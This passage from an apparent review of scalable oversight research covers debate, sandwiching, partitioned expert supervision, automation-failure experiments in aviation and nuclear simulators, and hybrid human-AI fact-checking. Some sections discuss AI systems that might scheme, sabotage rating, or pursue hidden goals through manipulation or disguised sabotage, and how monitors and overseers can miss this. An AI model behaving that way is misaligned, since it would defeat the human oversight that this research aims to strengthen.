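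Christiano and colleagues reply instead that the trained AI does not have to follow the person's decomposition. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which they consider important because solving the pieces independently can be very inefficient. This answers the worry that such an AI would be clumsy. It does less for oversight, because the AI being supervised then works with the whole problem while the person who shaped its training still saw only pieces.

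In theory, debate handles this problem best. An opponent who notices the pattern wins by pointing it out, and needs to show the judge only the five relevant lines. Irving and colleagues expect that, if their claims about lying hold, an honest debater could warn of an answer's bad consequences while most of the answer stays hidden. But the opponent must be able to see the pattern and must be trying to win, and two copies of one model may miss the same things. A judge who learns of the danger this way reaches the correct verdict in one case, but doesn't gain the familiarity with the company's systems that would help them think of the next danger.

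### Sandwiching and its reinterpretation

These proposals are hard to test because if nobody can judge the AI's work, nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. "Sandwiching" avoids this problem by using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The non-specialists work with the AI, and the experimenters compare the results with answers that specialists would accept. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early demonstration. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that they weren't given enough time to read. They did substantially better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone.

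Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts. On MMLU, participants who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. The researchers suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. They found no such pattern on QuALITY, where people could not have known the answers beforehand, so this explanation accounts for only half of the original result.

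The strategy looks better than it is because it can raise the score without anyone examining an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model is right on 70% of any set of questions. If the person answers those 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 82 correct, more than either would get alone. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same strategy gives 99.4, only 0.4 more than the model alone. In the main new experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, and structured research guidance from the same AI gave no overall advantage.

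### Experts who can only say what is wrong

Sandwiching needs specialists who know the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) considers problems that span so many fields that no single specialist knows the answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be certain that it is not heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from the answers that specialists rule out in this way.

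Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to the field of one expert. The experimenter picks an expert at random and asks only whether the answer is the one in their field. A "yes" supplies the correct answer. A "no" rules out one wrong option, and over many questions these rejected options are spread evenly over the wrong ones. When the AI is wrong, it has therefore picked the rejected option with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *r* is the rate at which it picks the rejected option, then

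accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*.

With four options and a rate of 10%, the estimate is 70%. The paper writes the same formula in terms of how often the AI avoids the rejected option.

The even spread is essential. If experts instead volunteered whichever rejections they found easiest, and these were absurd options no competent AI would choose, the rate would be zero and the estimate 100%, whatever the true accuracy. Picking the expert at random prevents this, but experts can still make mistakes. If 2% of the rejections in the four-option example ruled out the correct answer, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 66%, because the AI would often have chosen the option that the expert wrongly rejected. Yin and colleagues leave biased or uncertain experts, and experts with overlapping fields, to extensions of the method.

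Rejections also carry less information than correct answers. For an AI that is 70% accurate on four-option questions, about 386 rejections give the same precision as 100 correct answers. With 16 options and low accuracy, the estimates became very unstable. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, the estimate was 10.8% from rejections alone and 19.4% from ordinary answers. On a larger set of medical abstracts with fewer categories, the estimates were close, at 68.8% and 70.4%. In all these tests, the researchers generated the rejections from answer keys, so the results support the mathematics but do not show how reliably real specialists reject options.

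This is the most extreme division of labour among the proposals. Each expert answers one yes-or-no question about their own field, and nobody judges the case as a whole. The method produces an accuracy rate over many questions, which can help a company decide whether to use a system but cannot identify which answers are wrong. It also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could each confirm that a bug does not come from their component, but this would miss a fault that arises only from how two sound components interact.

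### Whether people should stay once AI judges better

All these methods assume that human judgement is worth having. Jain and colleagues ask what happens when AI raters become more accurate than people, as their own rater already was on a fact-checking task, and give three arguments for keeping people involved.

One is that AI judges and people have different weaknesses. An AI judge that is better on average may still fail unexpectedly on particular cases, and an agent that has learned to exploit its blind spots may not be able to exploit a person's. Their experiment partly supports this, since sending people the cases on which the AI was unsure gave better results than either achieved alone. This method does not help with errors the AI makes confidently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies an AI judge that passes on cases when it is unsure, cites such errors as a reason not to let any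 automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

The argument from values is that people are the source of information about what they want. Their values change, and an AI is unlikely to work out what they would want in a completely new situation without asking them. The argument from trust is that a capable AI might scheme, or deliberately sabotage the rating process. People can scheme too, but societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust.

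The case against starts from accuracy, since a person who overrules a better judge usually makes the result worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues concede that where AI alone consistently does better than people and AI together, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops".

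A critic of their position goes further and rejects the argument from values. The critic argues that people are inconsistent and that their conclusions depend on what they read first or how the arguments were framed, so an AI should learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. The critic adds that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict its verdict and treat the prediction as feedback. The committee would then not need to meet, and having real members would only give the AI somebody to manipulate. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues accept in a reply in *Human-AI Complementarity* that such predictions could change how much people take part in training, evaluation and monitoring.

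The prediction argument is hard to fault if the predictions are accurate, but the direct way to check them is to hold some of the meetings. It also assumes that the AI reports its predictions honestly, which the argument from trust gives reason to doubt. Trust is therefore the strongest of the three reasons for now. It favours overseers who can open the original records themselves, because a person who sees only what an untrusted AI has selected is poor protection against that AI. The argument from values is compatible with a much smaller role, in which people set goals and priorities and could do so without ever reading a log.

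Some of the researchers who developed this agenda at Google DeepMind left in 2026 to found Sampura Research, a London nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million from Coefficient Giving. They expect that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks, and they object that most research on scalable oversight replaces human judges with language models because that is cheaper and faster. For the first six months they plan to build better "judges" (people, AI systems or combinations of the two) to assess conversations and records of agents' actions. They plan to compare these judges on a public leaderboard. The judges would then be used in training and monitoring, and the group would later work on the specifications that judges apply.

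One commenter on the announcement doubted that the focus on people sets the group apart, since scalable oversight was always meant to extend human oversight. The commenter also asked how a leaderboard could score "value alignment" in cases where reasonable people disagree, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. Optimizing judges against a fixed measure could also reproduce the problem the group wants to solve, because the measure may poorly specify what people want. The founders intend their methods to transfer to ordinary capability tasks, but methods that do may speed up AI development as much as they improve its safety.

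## Simulator experiments in aviation and process control

Human-factors researchers were testing ways to divide work between people and machines long before anyone proposed debate or recursive reward modeling. In a simulator, they can give many people the same job, automate one task, and then make the automation fail, which no airline or power company would permit in real operations. Their results bear on both the claim that handing over routine work frees attention for understanding and the claim that people gain their understanding by doing that work.

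### Measuring awareness and staging failures

Experimenters measure situation awareness by stopping the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanking the screens and asking what was going on. They check the answers against the simulator's records. Endsley introduced this procedure in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, with questions on all three levels of awareness. In the billing migration, an experimenter might ask the overseer which batch the agent was copying, what it was doing with records that did not fit the new format, and whose bills would change next month.

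Some researchers object to blanking the screens. They argue that awareness includes knowing where to find a fact, so they ask questions while the displays are still visible. This objection has some force for agents, whose overseers can search a log. But people search a log only for things they have thought of, and questions answered from memory show whether the overseers had ever thought of the discounts.

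Experimenters stage failures in several ways. They can switch the automation off, so that the person has to take over. They can make it give wrong advice while everything looks normal, and count how many people follow it. Or they can make the equipment fail while the automation that helps run it keeps working. When a person oversees an agent with the help of an AI monitor, the equivalent failures are a monitor that crashes, a monitor that wrongly reports that all is well, and a working monitor watching an agent that goes wrong. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from comparing experiments that staged different failures.

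### Which task to automate

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people with a navigation task. They varied how much control people kept. People knew less about the situation under automation, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed. Keeping more control reduced the loss of awareness. Workload did not differ reliably between the conditions, so a lighter workload does not explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who receives a recommendation can find it plausible without putting together the facts they would need to make the decision themselves.

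Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides the work more finely, into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes the set-up of what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They gained points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so a good score required a strategy.

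The experiment compared ten ways of sharing the four functions, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times, at random times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times so the student could answer questions.

Automating implementation helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well when it stopped. Recovery was worst among those who had been queuing targets for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these people were thinking about future targets and ignoring the present state of the system. A user who gives a coding agent five jobs and starts planning the sixth is in a similar position.

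People dealt with fewer targets when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to overload. But one of the arrangements with shared planning was among those with the fewest missed targets, and an overseer usually has more reason to worry about omissions than about speed.

When the computer selected the option, students had a lower workload and better awareness, though their performance barely improved. The gain in awareness appeared only in questions about comprehension, such as which targets mattered most. This supports the claim that handing over work frees attention, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stay informed by making decisions.

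Comprehension did not guarantee recovery, however. In one arrangement, the student and the computer both suggested strategies, and the computer chose one and carried it out. This arrangement was among the best for comprehension but among the worst for taking over. An overseer who can answer questions about an agent's work may still be slow to step in, so anyone testing a division of work should measure both comprehension and takeover. The experiment supports only modest conclusions about understanding, because a ten-minute task with coloured boxes gave students little to learn about how the system behaves.

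### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general rule named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The rule is that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, performance improves and workload falls while the automation works, but people do worse when it fails.

The rule rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Onnasch, Wickens and two co-workers published in 2014. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by result. It counted two results as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings. It is +1 if the measured quantity rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it always falls.

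| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no effect in 3 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no effect in 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, higher in 2, no effect in 4 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, not worse in 4 |

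The benefit in routine running is clear. The other three averages are small, and those for workload and awareness are borderline statistically significant. Because the method uses ranks, a tau of −0.34 measures how consistently people did worse after a breakdown, not how much worse. The awareness row also combines people's answers to questions with their errors, such as following wrong advice, which the meta-analysis counted as signs of lost awareness.

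Its most influential finding is that the harm begins when automation selects actions as well as gathering or analysing information. Among the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people remember what they have produced themselves, so someone who chooses actions keeps a better picture of the situation. The advice was to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over.

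If that boundary is real, overseers can leave reading and analysis to AI but should make the decisions themselves. But the figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both.

In one of those two, the boundary also falls somewhere else. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Some worked unaided, and others had an aid that gave a diagnosis, an aid that also listed the necessary actions, or an aid that carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. Only the students whose aid carried out the actions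 had trouble returning to manual work. Those whose aid selected the actions but did not carry them out had no such trouble, although their aid was already past the supposed boundary.

The same experiment shows a risk that the rule does not cover. Students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. With each of the three aids, some students checked too little and accepted wrong diagnoses, regardless of the degree of automation. Letting a person choose the action therefore gives little protection when the analysis behind the choice is wrong, as with the deletion in the billing migration.

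Manzey and colleagues report that in two earlier studies with a similar task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to verify it. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. A second experiment in the 2012 paper found that incomplete checking was not the only cause. Some people saw the contradictory readings and discounted them, and others seem to have looked at them without taking them in. A record that an overseer opened the relevant file is therefore weak evidence that they understood it.

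A study of airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, gives better support for the boundary. Ice was building up on a simulated aircraft, and the correct response depended on whether it was on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and a second also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Performance fell further with the aid that recommended an action.

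*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds a smaller piece of evidence. In one condition, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing a weapon. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster on a monitoring task, which suggests that they were more alert but does not show that they knew more about the target.

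Together, these experiments give some reason to leave choices with the overseer, but they do not justify trusting whatever analysis an AI supplies for those choices.

### Licensed operators

Most of this evidence comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel doing unfamiliar work. Only one experiment tested how working professionals (air traffic controllers) performed after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

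Jamieson and Skraaning were answering Kaber, who had conceded that predictions from levels of automation were imprecise and unreliable. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels, because they are convenient and designers have nothing better, and to develop more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help if the underlying concepts are wrong. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels and later abandoned it. Pilots switch autopilot features on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit any such hierarchy. Many AI agents also work this way, since a user might let one edit files freely, require it to ask before running commands, and never let it access a server.

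Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect directly. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

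Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test, because the computer system guiding the operators never broke down or gave wrong advice. It took them through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and the staged failure was a valve that did not close. They find it unsurprising that a working aid does not make people worse at handling faults, and say it might well make them better.

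They also doubt the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators marked which plant parameters had been important, rather than answering questions while the simulator was paused. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve was open. One reply is that nobody has properly validated any measure of awareness for process control. That is a fair criticism of the field, but it does not show that this questionnaire measured what the operators knew at the time.

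Wickens and colleagues add that the study, with only eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect an effect, and that it did not measure routine performance. They would also give more weight to the operators' own reports, which described more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. This last objection is weaker because people are poor judges of their own awareness, but the operators were experienced, so their reports deserve a follow-up.

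The two sides were partly studying different things. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson's later article, argues that researchers have no clear idea which failures to stage. Experiments usually make one function stop or go wrong for no visible reason. In real accidents, a working system may act on false data, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a faulty sensor triggered an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

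The nuclear study resembles a case where a working monitor helps a human oversee a faulty AI agent, and it suggests that more help can leave the overseer better informed in that case. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the monitor itself fails. A company that adds a monitor could face either case, so the value of the nuclear result depends on how rarely the monitor fails and whether anyone would notice when it does.

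### Displays that show the automation's reasoning

If people lose track because a machine gives them only its conclusions, showing them more is a natural remedy. A leading model, from Chen and colleagues in 2014, describes three levels of what human-factors researchers call transparency. A display can show what the automation is trying to do, why it recommends an action, and what it expects to happen if the person agrees, including how uncertain that prediction is. These levels match the three levels of situation awareness fairly closely.

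Many of the experiments use a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles. The automation recommends which vehicles to send, and the participant accepts or changes the plan. The advice is sometimes wrong even though nothing has malfunctioned, because the commander's intent has changed, a vehicle has less fuel than the plan assumes, or a road is blocked. These failures of intent and context model an agent's mistakes better than an autopilot failure does. A researcher who has run several such experiments reports that reviews and meta-analyses, the latest from 2024, find that transparency can improve people's awareness, use of advice and recovery from failures.

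However, the meta-analysis of 18 experiments found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from breakdowns, although it had too few experiments to rule out such an effect. Skraaning and Jamieson have urged colleagues to be less enthusiastic about transparency, partly because the term can mean so many different things. Also, a display can show only what the automation has taken into account. In the billing migration, that would not have included the discounts.

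Experimenters write the explanations that these simulators display and know that they are accurate, but an AI agent's account of its own reasoning, like its other outputs, may be incomplete or wrong.

### Where the freed attention goes

Driving provides the largest body of evidence on what people do when a machine takes over routine work and they have to keep watching it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. In all of them, the car steered and controlled its own speed while the driver had to remain ready to take over. Nineteen took place on real roads, so the results do not depend on simulators alone.

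Mental workload did not differ reliably between manual and partly automated driving, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up unrelated tasks when the automation was on. On average, automating the routine part of driving did not lead them to pay more attention to the rest of it. They may have filled their spare capacity with other tasks, keeping their total workload the same, but the pooled results cannot establish this.

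The individual studies are less consistent. In one simulator experiment, drivers with automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues that let them anticipate events on the road, but they also spent more time on an unrelated task. Two road studies found that people turned to other activities mainly, or to a greater degree, when they already had experience with the system. This suggests that a division of work between AI and overseers could look safe in its first week and become less safe as people get used to it.

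Where people look is only a rough guide to what they understand, and an overseer can safely look away from a paused agent. Still, the driving studies support the attention-budget warning that people may spend the time they save on other things. Returning tasks to them at intervals is one way to bring their attention back.

### From simulators to agents

The main strength of these experiments is that the researcher decides who gets which form of help and knows the correct answer to every question. Observers of real work lack both advantages because people choose their own tools and silent defects may never be discovered. A company could use the same method by pausing an agent at random times, hiding the log and questioning the overseer.

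Simulators are much worse at showing how understanding builds up or decays. The students had known their systems for minutes or hours, so they had little knowledge to lose. Bainbridge was concerned that manual operators would lose their skills over years, and a single session cannot test that.

Staged failures are also too frequent. Experimenters usually put several into one session to collect enough data, and people who miss the first often catch the later ones. An overseer whose agent makes one serious mistake in a thousand tasks gets no such practice, so laboratory detection rates are probably too high. However, experiments with moving targets and aircraft may exaggerate the difficulty of taking over from an agent that can wait, because they put people under time pressure.

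The agents also change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One assumption is that the system in use is the same one the testers examined. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier work may behave differently from one week to the next without any announced update.

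Richard and colleagues also expect agents to make supervision harder, because their opacity, adaptation and delegation to other agents give operators a less accurate picture and less time to intervene. They do not assess how well people cope, since that requires experiments with human participants. Those experiments would need a stable record of the agent's performance, because researchers cannot tell whether an overseer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often it is right. If the agent kept changing, they would have to repeat the measurements on both the agent and its overseers.

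## Experiments on AI help for people who judge AI outputs

In the simulator experiments, people supervised a system that kept moving. In other experiments, people do a smaller task that every overseer also faces, deciding whether one finished piece of AI work is right. Experimenters can score thousands of these judgements against an answer key, so they can compare many ways of dividing the judging between people and AI.

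### When the pair does worse than its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite, reviews 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Complementarity, in which the combination beats both, was therefore not the usual result.

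It mattered a great deal which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, working together added 0.46 standard deviations to their performance. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
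| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on how well that person judged when to overrule it. Explanations and confidence scores, which researchers had studied heavily, made no significant difference. Only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. On average, they showed a small gain that could easily have been due to chance.

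These experiments are now old, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the ones from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Still, if people help least on tasks where the AI is already better than they are, tasks where their help is useful will become harder to find as AI improves.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues looked for a way around this problem. Even if an AI is the better judge overall, people may be better on some cases, and the AI's own uncertainty may show which ones. Hybridization means using either the AI's or the human's judgement on each case, whichever is expected to be more reliable.

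The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers, three per sentence, had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view was the answer key. The AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the researchers took the most common verdict as the rater's answer and the share of remaining attempts with that verdict as its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable attempts, the confidence was 0.61.

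The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who did the same task, who had no special training in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

The total then works out as follows:

1. Judging everything alone, the AI gets about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences right.
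2. On the 280 doubtful ones, it gets about 169 right and people get about 200.
3. Using people's votes for those 280 adds about 30 correct answers, which makes about 1,712, or 89.3%.

This beats the AI alone, and people have to look at only 15% of the sentences. But an overseer who received only the doubtful sentences would miss more than half of the AI's errors. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were in the doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were in the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident.

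The researchers also chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This probably inflated the measured gain a little, although many other cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### What to show the person

A person's attention is most useful on the 280 doubtful sentences, but an AI assistant's advice is also least reliable there. Jain and colleagues tested whether the assistant could still help with these sentences. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, while the others saw various parts of the AI rater's output, such as its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence score.

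The table gives accuracy on the doubtful sentences for three of the groups, and splits it by whether the AI's own verdict was correct.

| What raters saw | All doubtful sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

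The 45% figure is not in the paper but follows from the other numbers in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than unaided raters judging the same sentences, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. This happened even though several on-screen warnings said the AI could be misleading. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to over-reliance. Showing only the verdict had no statistically clear effect of that kind, though it came close.

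The middle row is evidence-only assistance, in which the AI shows sources and quotations but no reasoning, verdict or confidence score. It was the only form that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. A likely reason is that an AI can find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the page doesn't see the AI's faulty reasoning.

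In terms of the four stages of automation, the assistant gathered information and did some of the analysis by selecting quotations. It left the rest of the analysis and the choice to the person. Selecting quotations seems to have been the useful part, since raters who saw the search results without selected quotations did no better than unaided raters.

One group of raters saw a short debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. The debate neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored it. This was a weak test of debate as a method, because the model had not been trained to argue both sides and the debate was twice as long as any other form of help.

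A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. With the bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Every form of help also increased the average time people spent on a sentence. The only saving in human attention came from the other 1,638 sentences, which the AI had already dealt with.

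The case for evidence-only assistance is weaker than the table suggests. Its advantage over unaided work had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same baseline. If none of them worked, at least one result that strong could appear by chance in up to about one in five experiments like this. Evidence-only assistance's overall lead over reasoning with verdicts was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that reasoning with verdicts did harm when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

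### What happened when the raters got better

Jain and colleagues ran the evidence-only version again with 264 people to get enough votes on each sentence. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, or about 237 of the 280. Combining these votes with the AI's confident answers raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the highest in the study.

However, that run was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% without assistance came from the first wave of raters. The two-point difference could therefore reflect practice as well as the evidence. A third wave of experiments, which used the same pool of people after still more practice, makes this look likely. Unaided raters individually got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. With raters' majority votes on the doubtful sentences, hybridization reached 90.3% without assistance and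 90.5% with evidence.

On the doubtful sentences, the practised raters were right 74.1% of the time when they worked alone. Seeing evidence did not significantly improve their accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly worse than working alone. Novices given the same full output had done at least as well as without it.

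A person who knows little about a task loses little accuracy by following an assistant that is right 60% of the time. As the person's own judgement improves, accepting the assistant's mistaken verdicts more often means giving up a correct judgement of their own. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason, and they suggest building assistants that teach.

The comparison between waves is relevant to the claim that routine work produces understanding. Unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1% with practice, about as much as it had risen with evidence-only assistance in the second wave. The raters had practised by checking sentences, which is the work that hybridization mostly takes away. But practice was not randomly assigned, and some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Some raters had also practised on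 other teams' fact-checking tasks.

### Nine kinds of question

Fact-checking suited hybridization because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried hybridization on 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some questions asked for facts, while others tested expert knowledge, puzzle-solving or understanding of long stories. The questions closest to overseeing an agent came from three datasets containing records of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. The rater had to decide whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

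The AI was GPT-5-mini, which answered each question 20 times. The unaided human answers came from 420 people. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They fitted their routing rules on part of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. On those, the AI got 68.9% right, people's majority votes got 49.9%, and the best routing rule got 69.3%.

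A gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions out of 952. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing an effect that small from luck, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

One cause was that few cases were worth routing, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect router, which picked the right answer whenever either side had it, would therefore have scored about 78%. The other cause was that the AI's confidence did not show on which questions people were right and it was wrong. A standard measure of this is the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. On the three deception datasets, it was about 0.5, which is no better than chance. On one of them, the AI's confidence stayed high even though about 40% of its answers were wrong. Neither rescaling the confidence scores nor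 changing the cut-off can fix this, because neither adds information about which answers are right.

People and the AI seemed to miss different kinds of deception. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering a user towards giving out a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. In records of agents doing office tasks, people recognised patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI detected sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a payment of the wrong amount. A company could in principle route cases by type of threat instead of by confidence. But these patterns come from a small number of cases, and a router would have to identify the type of threat before anyone had found the threat itself.

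### Showing two answers

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In top-2 assistance, the person sees the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then gives their own answer. The second option is meant to stop people from simply accepting the first.

Individual accuracy on these hard questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

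Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. On the definition used here, the averages do not show over-reliance, because people did no worse than they would have done alone. It does appear on 15 individual questions, which unaided people answered correctly by majority vote but people who saw two wrong suggestions did not. Several of these were tedious puzzles that a careful person could solve, and people seem to have used the suggestions to avoid the work. However, on 24 questions, a correct suggestion led people to the right answer when they would otherwise have been wrong.

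The difference seems to depend on how much work it takes to check a suggestion. A reader who has missed a detail in a long story can check a suggested answer by going back to the relevant passage. But a suggested answer to a long logic puzzle does not make the puzzle quicker to solve, so the reader has to either solve it anyway or trust the answer.

### Splitting the question up

Subtask delegation is a practical version of factored cognition in which the AI splits a question into parts, answers the parts it is sure of, and leaves the rest to a person. Here GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and asked for human help when its confidence on a part was below 0.8, which happened for one part in five. People could also see and change its other answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

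The method worked on questions that require a chain of facts, such as who won the election held in the year a certain person was born. Accuracy on the hard questions of this type was 55%, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. About half the parts of these questions went to people, who could look each one up separately.

On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI scored exactly 62.5% on its own. It sent people only 0.5% of the parts, so they contributed almost nothing to the answers.

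On deception, the method failed completely. The hard test questions included 17 from the three deception datasets. Unaided people got 9 of them right by majority vote, and the AI alone got 14. With subtask delegation, the number was zero. (The paper's introduction gives the effect on deception as zero percentage points, but its detailed results show that accuracy itself fell to zero.)

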